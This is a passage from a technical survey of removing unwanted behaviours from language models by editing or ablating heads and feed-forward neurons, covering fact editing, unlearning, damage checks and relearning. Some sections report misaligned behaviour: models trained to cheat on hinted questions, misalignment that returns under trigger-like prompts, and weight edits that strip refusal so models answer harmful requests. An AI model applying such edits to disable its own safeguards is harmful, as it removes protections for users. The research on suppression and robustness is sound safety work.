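Islam et al. and Su et al. searched only among heads. An informal experiment from 2026 is more relevant here because its search could also choose parts of feed-forward layers. It used a Qwen2.5-7B model that gave bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The candidates were 784 heads and 224 feed-forward slices of 2,368 neurons each. A greedy search added one candidate at a time, rejecting any that hurt performance too much on unrelated science questions. The final set contained 17 heads and no feed-forward slices, even though fine-tuning had changed the feed-forward layers.

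Each run replaced the outputs of the 17 heads with those the same heads had produced in the original, well-behaved model on the same prompt. Another language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which version had produced them.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Retrained model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
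| Three safe examples added to the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the residual stream | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Replacing the heads nearly restored the original behaviour and did much better than removing a single direction. The same procedure restored less of it in Llama-3.1-8B, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. With so few questions and only one training run per model, only the large differences are trustworthy.

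The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the heads. Heads take the output of earlier layers as input, so the head outputs copied from the original model also reflect its feed-forward layers. Setting the same 17 heads to zero would remove their contribution without substituting the original model's, and might well give a worse result. The method also requires running the original model alongside the retrained one.

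When the target was sycophancy in an ordinary assistant, the same kind of search chose three feed-forward slices as well as nine heads. Setting all twelve to zero lowered the rate of sycophantic answers only from 97% to 78%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 98% to 95%. The experiment didn't test the heads and slices separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

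## Writing the change into the weights

Most of the changes described so far need extra code while the model runs, and anyone who runs the model without that code gets the behaviour back. A permanent change alters the weights, so standard software can run the edited model. Some ablations can be converted exactly into weight edits, but others have no simple equivalent.

### Which ablations convert

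A head writes to the residual stream through its own slice of the layer's output matrix, W_O(h) in the formula for r(h, i). In GPT-2 Small, that slice has 64 rows and 768 columns. Setting all 49,152 entries to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the head at every position on every input. The head's other matrices are less convenient to edit because, for example, several heads share one value matrix in Llama 3 and many other recent models, so zeroing it would disable all of them.

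For a feed-forward neuron, the equivalent edit sets its value vector to zeros. One can also rewrite the vector, as Li and Gao did for the preference for answer A. A milder rewrite would subtract only the part of the vector that points along A's unembedding vector. The neuron would then stop pushing directly towards A, but later layers could still use what it writes in other directions.

| Change at run time | Equivalent weight edit |
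|---|---|
| Set a head's output to zero | Set its slice of the output matrix to zero |
| Multiply a head's output by s | Multiply its slice by s |
| Replace a head's output with a fixed average | Zero the slice and add the average to the layer's output bias |
| Set a neuron's output to zero | Set its value vector to zero |
| Ablate at some token positions only | No simple equivalent |
| Insert the output from another prompt | None, because the weights contain no second prompt |
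| Cut one edge | No simple equivalent |

(The third row needs an output bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds every time. GPT-2 has one, but Llama models would need an extra one.)

An edge is hard to cut in the weights because each later component reads the sum of everything in the residual stream, so no weight belongs to just one sender and one receiver. If the receiver were changed to ignore the directions in which the sender writes, it would also lose what other components write in those directions. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes in at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, but the model's 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions to avoid overlapping. Making the 12-edge cut in GPT-2 Small permanent would take further training so that the weights reproduce its effect.

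A method that chooses different components for each prompt can't be written into the weights either. This rules out the full version of UniBias, but switching off its fixed list of eight heads in Llama-2 7B could be written into the weights directly, provided those heads can be off at every position.

### Removing one direction from every writer

Another permanent edit removes a direction instead of a component. Let r be a vector of length 1 in the residual stream, written as a column. For a matrix W whose rows are vectors that the model writes to the stream, the edit is

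W′ = W − W r rᵀ

This edit subtracts from each row the part that lies along r. With r = (1, 0), a value vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Applying the edit to the token and position embeddings, every layer's attention and feed-forward output matrices, and their biases prevents every part of the model from writing along r. It is the permanent version of what Wang did at run time, when he deleted two directions at every layer to stop in-context copying.

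Although a single list of 768 numbers specifies this edit in GPT-2 Small, the edit changes all 144 heads and all 36,864 value vectors, which makes it about as wide a joint intervention as possible. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in a range of open chat models depended largely on a single direction. Such a result shows that many components may write along the same direction. Because the edit also affects every backup component that does so, the result can't establish that one component produces the behaviour or that changing one would be enough to remove it.

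Removing the direction r from the weights also removes anything else that uses it. If r were A's own unembedding direction, A's logit would stay roughly constant whatever the question, so the model could no longer prefer A when A is right. Wang's deletions similarly did bad damage to predictions on ordinary text.

### Training only the chosen components

Zeroing a component treats all inputs alike. Training can be more selective. One freezes every other weight and adjusts the chosen components by gradient descent, so they could learn to stop promoting A when B is right and to keep promoting it when A is right. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used an objective of this kind to make models forget facts:

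L = λ1 · L(forget) + λ2 · L(retain) + λ3 · L(ordinary text)

The first term is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer it should forget, so this term falls as p falls. The other two are the usual losses on facts to keep and on general text.

With this extra freedom, the chosen components may learn to oppose the behaviour while the frozen ones go on producing it, and the score on the training questions would be the same as if the behaviour had been removed. The choice of components can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that the components that matter can shift during training, although ranking them by gradients partly predicted which ones would matter afterwards.

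Attention weights are harder to rewrite than feed-forward weights because a head's output is an average over other positions, which dilutes new content written into its value matrix. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that installing a new behaviour in attention worked only when the edit also changed the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends. The strength of that change had to be adjusted for each head, because heads' attention scores differ in scale by orders of magnitude. Amplifying something a head already did was much easier and succeeded in 88% to 91% of trials. Silencing a head through its output slice avoids the dilution because it adds no new content.

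### Editing a fact in the feed-forward layers

Researchers have compared attention and feed-forward weight edits most directly in knowledge editing, which changes single facts. A typical test edits the model to output that the Space Needle is in a city other than Seattle. The new answer is deliberately false, so the model can't have learned it already.

The standard early methods were ROME and MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They change only feed-forward output matrices, which they treat as a memory that maps keys to outputs. The key is the list of coefficients k_n with which a layer's neurons fire on the subject, here "Space Needle". Let the columns of K1 be the keys of the facts to change, the columns of V1 the outputs wanted for them, and the columns of K0 the keys of facts to keep. The change to the matrix W0 is then

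Δ = (V1 − W0K1) K1ᵀ (K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted and current outputs. The rest of the formula spreads the correction over the neurons in the way that least disturbs the kept facts. For a single fact, the formula shifts every value vector in the layer along the same direction by different amounts, so editing even one layer changes thousands of neurons.

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's words, restored some layers' outputs from the normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose the layer, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If tracing helps, ROME should work best in the layers where tracing located each fact. At layer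 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME reached over 96% of the maximum possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. More importantly, this high success rate shows that one can override a fact from almost any layer, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores that fact. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a behaviour. Tracing predicted success best in another variant, but even there a fixed early-to-middle layer was a better choice than the layer picked by tracing.

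*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that new facts were easier to write into the half of a model outside a task's circuit than into the circuit itself, and that editing the full model worked best.

Later work looked at what such edits do inside the model. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes a head in layer 15 that copied the word "controller" from the prompt. After an edit to the feed-forward layers alone, the same head, itself unedited, produced the new answer, "Intel". The study suggests that edits may leave the stored fact in place and only add a signal to the circuit. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined several editing methods in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. They found a consistent pattern in which attention in the middle and late layers mostly promoted the new answer, while attention and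 feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one. Suppression is enough to correct a fact, but it leaves traces of the old one that further training might uncover.

### Adding attention weights to the edit

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the toxic-text trial, tried updating both kinds of weight in *PMET*. Their method looks for adjustments to the attention and feed-forward outputs that together produce the new fact, then writes only the feed-forward part into the weights. In one comparison, they also wrote in the attention part. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. Generalisation is success on reworded prompts, specificity is success on related facts that should not change, and the overall score combines these two with success on the original prompts.

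| Number of edits | Weights changed | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | feed-forward | 96.1 | 80.1 | 91.1 |
| 1,000 | both | 96.8 | 78.9 | 90.8 |
| 10,000 | feed-forward | 92.8 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| 10,000 | both | 93.5 | 68.6 | 84.9 |

Changing attention weights as well as feed-forward weights made the edits generalise slightly better but damaged other facts more, and the damage grew with the number of edits. Success on the original prompts stayed the same. The joint version added the attention change to a full feed-forward change, so it may have done more damage simply because it changed more.

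*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the change between attention and feed-forward weights. Its method, IntAttn-Edit, computes a separate update for each kind of weight with the formula above, then multiplies the attention update by α and the feed-forward update by 1 − α. Liu, Wang and colleagues set α to attention's share of the total causal-tracing effect, which gave 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. They present the method as the first to edit both kinds of weight, although the *PMET* comparison had done so two years earlier.

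The next table compares it with MEMIT, which changes only the feed-forward layers, after 500 edits. ZsRE and WikiData are two sets of test facts. Locality is the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stayed the same.

| Model and facts | Edit success, both | Edit success, MEMIT | Locality, both | Locality, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 86.2 | 83.6 | 34.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 92.1 | 91.1 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
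| Mistral-7B, WikiData | 77.8 | 72.2 | 35.9 | 32.8 |

The joint edit was better on both measures in all three comparisons, though mostly by only 1 to 3 points. Its better locality may come partly from the smaller feed-forward change, and neither method scored high on locality. Liu and colleagues also varied α while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Edit success peaked at moderate values in both models, which is more direct evidence for changing both kinds of weight than the comparison with MEMIT. The disagreement with *PMET* may therefore come from the amount of change, since a small attention change helped when it replaced part of the feed-forward change, but a full attention change did harm when added to the feed-forward change.

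### Facts that the model has to use

Attention made a much larger difference when the model had to reason with an edited fact. For example, to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, the model has to work out "Portugal" and then look up its head of state, which takes two steps, or hops. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts but only 12.5% of questions with several hops.

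*CaKE* (2025) explains why editing one layer can fail here. The edited layer responds when the subject appears in its input. If "Portugal" emerges only in a later layer, the edited layer never receives it, and the model retrieves the old fact in later layers. An unwanted behaviour could survive a weight edit in the same way if some inputs trigger it only after the edited layer.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each edge in GPT-2 Large contributed to answering a multi-hop question and kept the top 4,000. They then trained small added matrices only on the attention and feed-forward parts that those edges connect. They tested this on 1,000 cases against three other choices of what to train.

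| What they trained | Direct questions, % | Several hops, % |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the circuit, both kinds | 73.17 | 67.73 |
| Whole model | 61.40 | 39.30 |
| All feed-forward layers | 58.85 | 26.00 |
| Random edges, same number | 26.35 | 15.13 |

Changing attention heads and feed-forward layers together in the circuit beat changing feed-forward layers alone by 42 points on multi-hop questions. Training the whole model instead of all the feed-forward layers gains 13 points, but it adds other components as well as attention. Restricting the training to the circuit gains another 28. Isolating the effect of attention would require comparing the full circuit with its feed-forward parts alone and its attention parts alone.

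The advantage over the best rival method, which trains on extra multi-hop questions, was 15 points in GPT-2 Large but only 3 in GPT-J. Two model families are too few to establish a trend with size. Neither Liu's nor Zhao's group measured relearning (retraining to bring the old answer back), so the gains show how well the new fact works, not whether the old one is gone.

### Forgetting facts in chosen places

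Unlearning is closer than fact editing to removing a behaviour, because it aims to make a model lose information. Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to train in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task the model had to forget that certain athletes play basketball while remembering which athletes play other sports.

Two of the methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, picked the components with the largest effect on the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each component's output. Both methods gave sets that mixed attention and feed-forward weights. The researchers also made a set by hand from the feed-forward layers where the model looks up the sport. They found these layers by training probes to read the sport from the residual stream and noting where accuracy rose quickly, at layers 2 to 7 or 8. These three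 sets and a random set all had the same number of weights.

| Components trained | Basketball facts, % | Other sports, % | Basketball, multiple choice, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup feed-forward layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing, both kinds | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching, both kinds | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
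| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random set | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

After the set of components chosen by attribution patching was trained, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues argue that such sets consist largely of components that turn the stored fact into an answer. Blocking these components leaves the fact available to any other route. In support of this, the researchers used probes to recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models trained this way.

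A feed-forward-only change thus beat two joint ones, the clearest case against assuming that a joint change is always better. The choice of stage seems to have mattered more than the kind of component. The researchers chose to leave heads out of the lookup set, although they found heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport. Training the whole model also did nearly as well on multiple choice, with a slightly lower MMLU score. The 11% needs some caution too, because each question offered four sports and a model that had simply forgotten would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball".

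The researchers tested relearning on a task in which they had replaced individual athletes' sports with wrong ones. They retrained each edited model on the right answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits to the causal-tracing sets, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But the paper's appendix describes training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or even random components as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test. The result is therefore better evidence against editing the causal-tracing sets than for editing the lookup layers. On a broader collection of facts, no edited model regained more than 7%, so the test showed little difference between them.

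The researchers also tried zeroing individual weights instead of training them, using a learned mask that removed about 6 million weights in one analysis. Masking the lookup layers again produced the most robust forgetting on multiple-choice questions for a given number of weights removed.

In all these experiments the true location of the information is unknown. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details, such as phone numbers, of six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method erased the details much more robustly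 when it was given the true locations.

This is good evidence that precise targeting helps once someone knows the target. But the researchers scattered the information at random through attention and feed-forward weights, and a model is unlikely to store what it learns in normal training that way. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of component to change in an ordinary model. The amount of wanted knowledge lost also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning methods fixed, and found that models lost less wanted knowledge when their representations of wanted and unwanted knowledge overlapped less.

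Resistance to relearning is still hard to achieve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had removed. It attributes this recovery to changes along the dominant directions of the model's representations, which retraining easily reverses, and reports that changes along minor directions mostly survived. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) found that resistance depended on the attention weights, but it used a one-layer toy model with no feed-forward layers, so it could not compare attention weights with feed-forward weights.

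### From facts to behaviours

Evidence about facts carries over to behaviours only in part. A feed-forward edit can target a fact because the words for its subject produce a recognisable key. The preference for answer A has no subject and appears on questions about any topic, so an edit would have to respond to something that multiple-choice questions share, or change the component for every input. The best kind of component to edit may also differ. Feed-forward layers are a natural place to change what a model associates with a name, but a preference for whichever option comes first depends on order, which attention handles.

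Model size also limits the evidence. The comparisons of attention and feed-forward edits described here used models of at most 9 billion parameters. *PMET* also edited a 20-billion-parameter model, but tested adding attention weights to the edit only in GPT-J.

The warning from Hase's group probably applies to behaviours too, because a later experiment found something similar for one. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked for heads whose outputs could be adjusted to make a model answer more truthfully. It tested 24 randomly chosen heads, searching for the best adjustment to each one separately. Five of them each worked as well as a set of 16 heads, though a probe could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. With a freely chosen adjustment, even a head that has little to do with a behaviour can apparently control it. Setting a head's output slice to zero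 involves no such choice, so if the behaviour stops, that is better evidence that the head was helping to produce it.

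## Checking that the behaviour is gone and the rest of the model is intact

Someone who has changed a set of heads and neurons usually knows only that the score fell on the questions used to choose the set. The change may work only on those questions, or the model may have become worse at everything. The behaviour may also return when someone rewords a prompt. Six checks help separate these possibilities, roughly in order of increasing effort.

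| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. New prompts, with full answers | The set fits only the questions that produced it, or the score misses later parts of the answer |
| 2. Many random sets, matched for size, layer and kind of component | Most changes of that size would have had the same effect |
| 3. Each half of the joint set alone | The heads or the neurons did all the work |
| 4. Unrelated abilities and fluency | The behaviour stopped because the model broke |
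| 5. Reworded and adversarial prompts | The behaviour is still there but needs a different cue |
| 6. Brief retraining | A few training steps bring the behaviour back |

Checking that the behaviour is gone requires full answers, because a logit score covers only one position. An edit might stop a model from beginning its reply with "A" but still let it write "The correct option is A".

### An audit of heads chosen for bias

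Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, applied several of these checks to DiffHeads, a method that tries to reduce social bias by disabling attention heads. DiffHeads asks a model questions that compare two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. DiffHeads scores each head separately on the unfair and fair responses, then disables the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones. Alam used 60 questions to choose ten heads in each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 80 new questions.

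At first, the heads seemed to respond to length rather than bias, since responses that pick a group tend to be shorter than refusals. Alam gave every head a second score by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. The correlation between the two scores was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, and the results of four further correlational controls were also consistent with the length explanation.

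Alam had predicted that the heads would track response length, but an experiment contradicted this. Alam asked the same 60 questions with two extra prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence, so that length and fairness no longer went together. Among the one-sentence responses, which averaged ten tokens, length explained only 1% of the variance in the heads' scores, while the scores' correlation with the unfair label was about 0.7. The earlier correlation with length came mostly from differences between prompts, and the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variance.

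Ruling out response length did not confirm that the heads respond to bias. Of the 60 one-sentence responses, 59 either had both the unfair label and a group's name or had neither, partly because a response must name a group to be labelled unfair. The heads may therefore respond to words such as "women" rather than to unfairness. A search for heads behind the preference for answer A has the same problem. Answer A is always listed first in the original questions, so correlations on those questions cannot show whether a head responds to the letter or to the position.

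Alam then disabled the chosen heads. DiffHeads does not fully specify its scoring formula, so Alam tried two interpretations, which selected mostly different heads. The table gives unfair responses as a share of the responses that Alam's labelling rule could classify.

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.762 | 0.708 |
| Chosen heads disabled, first reading | 0.775 | 0.582 |
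| Chosen heads disabled, second reading | 0.873 | 0.795 |
| Random heads disabled, lowest to highest | 0.641 to 1.000 | 0.603 to 0.886 |

Unfairness fell in only one of the four cases, by 0.127 in Llama. In that case the rule couldn't classify 25 of the 80 responses (31%), so Alam attributed the drop to damage and excluded the result.

The last row shows why a single random control proves little. Alam drew ten random sets for each model, replacing every chosen head with another from the same layer, and left out the three sets that made more than 20% of responses unclassifiable. In Qwen, one of the remaining sets lowered unfairness by 0.12, while another made every classifiable response unfair. A set of heads with no effect would look harmful if compared only with the first of these and very successful if compared only with the second.

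A finding of no effect also needs evidence that the test could have detected one. Alam disabled the heads that scored highly only on the fair responses. This made 8 fair responses unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and made no unfair responses fair, so 80 questions were enough to detect an effect of that size. The result doesn't show that these heads are special in Qwen, because the resulting rate there was well inside the range for randomly chosen heads.

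A technical failure can also look like a finding of no effect. Alam discarded an early run because the code that disabled the heads had silently stopped working, which made the edit appear to do nothing. Later runs began with a check that the edit changed the next-token probabilities and the generated text.

The audit covers one method and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it used 60 questions to choose heads, where the original study used 2,516. It therefore doesn't show that attention heads play no part in bias. But a much simpler change, dropping the instruction to play a persona that came with the questions, did work. It lowered Qwen's rate from 0.967 to 0.180 on 61 questions, with every head intact.

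### Controls for a joint change

A random control for a joint set should match that set's number of heads and number of neurons in each layer. Sets drawn from one mixed pool would be nearly all neurons, because neurons far outnumber heads. Neurons also differ greatly in how often they fire, and a control made of neurons that don't fire on the test questions would be too weak a comparison. Also matching the average output of the neurons in the two sets would avoid this.

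The random sets should leave out the chosen components, unlike Wang's layer-matched control for Pythia-2.8B.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen set is no better than a random one, its chance of beating all n random sets is 1/(n + 1), which is 50% with one random set, 9% with ten and 5% with nineteen.

The third check changes the chosen heads and the chosen neurons separately. If changing the heads alone removes the behaviour, changing the neurons too only adds a risk of damage. If neither change does much alone but the two together do, both are needed. Changing the chosen heads together with random neurons is also useful. If this works as well as changing the full joint set, the choice of neurons doesn't matter.

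### How damaged text comes to count as success

Most scores for unwanted behaviour count how often a model does something bad, such as insulting someone, picking a social group or answering A. Breaking a model can improve all of these scores, because a model that outputs gibberish rarely does any of these things.

One of Alam's earlier tests shows how unclassifiable responses can distort the result. On 100 questions, the intact Qwen model gave 98 unfair responses and 2 fair ones. With a random set of heads disabled, it gave 80 unfair, 2 fair and 18 unclassifiable responses. The unfair rate appears to fall from 0.98 to 0.80 if all 100 responses are counted, but it is 0.976, almost unchanged, among the 82 that could be classified.

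Leaving out unclassifiable responses is necessary, but damage can still distort the results. Suppose a model gives 56 unfair and 24 fair responses, an unfair rate of 0.70, and damage then makes 24 of the unfair ones unreadable. The rate among the rest falls to 32/56 = 0.57, even though no response has become fair. This may be what happened in the Llama case that Alam excluded. Some damaged text also stays classifiable. In the test with 100 questions, 34 responses showed signs of damage such as doubled words, nearly twice as many as the labelling rule rejected. A report should therefore give the number of unreadable responses and compare the two versions of the model question by question, using only questions that both answered readably.

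Removing a behaviour can also damage the model mainly on the prompts that trigger the behaviour. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong option. They then tried to remove the cheating by further training that didn't target particular components. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. Of the questions the model answered correctly without the hint, the cheating rate is the share on which it switched to the hinted option when shown the hint.

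| Version | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Trained to cheat | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| PEARL | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

(PEARL, their own method, is a form of reinforcement learning that also starts from partly written bad answers and rewards the model for recovering.)

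Gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate of the five methods, but the model then answered almost no hinted questions correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so the model probably gave no usable answer to most of them. On questions without a hint, accuracy was only about 7 points lower than before the removal. Testing only unrelated abilities would have shown a moderate loss but not the collapse on hinted questions.

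Disabling only a few heads can cause similar damage. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B largely lost the ability to recognise patterns in a prompt when more than three induction heads were disabled. The model's outputs were broken, so the lower score reflected more than the loss of that one ability.

### Whether changing enough components suppresses anything

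A joint change might work only because it changes more of the model. A large enough disturbance will stop any behaviour, so a joint set could outperform a heads-only set even if the neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour.

This objection is correct about large changes. One can answer it by applying each kind of change at several sizes and plotting how much of the behaviour disappears against how much ability the model loses. In the invented example below, each cell gives the percentage of the preference for A that a change removes, followed by how many points of accuracy the model loses on unrelated questions.

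| Size of change | Joint set | Heads only | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 / 0.5 | 25 / 0.5 | 3 / 0.5 |
| 5% | 70 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 10 / 2 |
| 10% | 90 / 3 | 60 / 4 | 35 / 10 |
| 20% | 98 / 15 | 85 / 18 | 95 / 40 |

At a size of 20%, the random set removes almost as much of the preference as the joint set, so removal results at this size alone could not answer the objection. The choice of components clearly matters at 5%, where the joint set removes 70% of the preference with a loss of one point, while the random set removes 10% with a loss of two.

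It is just as important to compare the joint set with heads alone at the same size of change. The joint set at 10% removes 45 percentage points more of the behaviour than heads alone at 5%. But heads alone remove 60% when their change is also 10%, so 15 of those points come from the larger change and 30 from including neurons. If the joint and heads-only curves coincided, the neurons would contribute nothing except a larger change.

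The size of an edit is better measured by how much it changes the residual stream than by the number of components, because a head usually writes much more to the stream than a neuron does. This measure is the average length of the change vector as a percentage of the stream's own length. All the curves should also use the same kind of replacement value.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, compared two ways of reducing recall of memorised text in Pythia-70M. The first trained the model to stop distinguishing memorised from ordinary passages along one direction per layer. The second penalised the difference between them in every direction, and was run at four strengths. For each nat of loss on other text, the first reduced recall 6.6 times as much as the second did at its best strength.

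A ratio like this is convenient but can mislead by itself, because a tiny change may have an excellent ratio and remove almost nothing. The comparison with a model trained to refuse is clearer. Rupa and Andy's method lowered the log probability of memorised text by 3.25 nats per token and retained 88.6% of the model's capability. The refusing model was worse on both measures, with a reduction of 1.05 nats per token and 79.4% of capability retained.

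### Changes that work through a dormant route

An edit can also pass the first four checks without changing the components that produce the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found this problem in subspace patching, which replaces only the part of a component's output that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers often find the direction by training it to change the model's answer.

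Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 · first + 2 · second + 1 · third

The third value contains x and affects the output. The first also contains x, but it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

When x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We patch in values from a run with x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third value changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching only along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in the first value to raise the second from 0 to 2, and leaves the third, which normally determines the output, unchanged.

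Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object sentences. They trained a direction in feed-forward layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the right name's lead over the wrong one, while patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Removing that part should not have weakened a patch that relied on the model's usual route.

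Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of whole = effect of part + effect of the rest

If swapping the whole state shifts the answer by 2 and a trained direction within it shifts the answer by 5, the rest of the state must shift it by −3. Training for the largest effect tends to find such directions. Across six small models, trained directions had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of the excess disappeared when the directions were trained to match the effect of the whole swap instead.

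They recommend measuring the effect of the whole swap at the same place and reporting the trained effect as a multiple of it. If the whole swap does nothing, they recommend not treating the trained effect as evidence that the model uses that place. They also suggest repeating the test with later attention patterns frozen. Freezing them removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole swap's effect, which means that many trained directions worked by changing where later heads attended. A change to a feed-forward layer may therefore act mainly through attention.

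A joint change needs the same scrutiny, even when it only disables whole components. Suppose a head gives answer A a lead of 2, and on the test questions a neuron adds 3 to that lead while a second head subtracts 3. A search may find that disabling the neuron lowers the lead to −1, which makes the preference for A seem to be gone. But the first head still adds 2, so the model still answers A on questions where neither the neuron nor the second head is active. Disabling the second head as well would reveal this, because the lead would return to 2. There are many more such cancelling pairs in a search over both heads and neurons than in a search over heads alone.

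Researchers disagree about whether to call these effects illusions. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such a direction may reveal real structure that the model could use on other inputs. A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction uses a dormant route. Makelov's group also trained a direction in the residual stream that removed 140.7% of the name's lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, yet further tests supported it as part of the model's normal computation. For someone removing a behaviour, whether the edit keeps working on different inputs matters more than what the effects are called.

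### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

After rewording the test questions, a harder test is to use prompts that resemble the conditions in which the behaviour arose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad data, and tested three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. All three could make a model look well behaved in standard tests, but the harmful behaviour returned when the prompt resembled the original training data or the inoculation instruction.

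*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal vectors closer to those of the inoculation instruction. A tester could rank a large pool of prompts by this similarity and examine the closest ones first, though this would miss triggers that work in some other way.

These studies show that rewording questions at random may miss the few contexts in which a suppressed behaviour still appears. For the preference for A, those might be exam papers with a particular layout, or prompts in which several earlier answers were A. The studies suppressed behaviours by training, so they don't show how often changing selected heads and neurons fails in the same way.

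### How quickly retraining restores the behaviour

In the most relevant retraining study, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of attention and feed-forward layers together. They removed or weakened a refusal direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that the models stopped refusing harmful requests. They then trained all the weights further in two separate experiments. One used 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The other used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

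| Model | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

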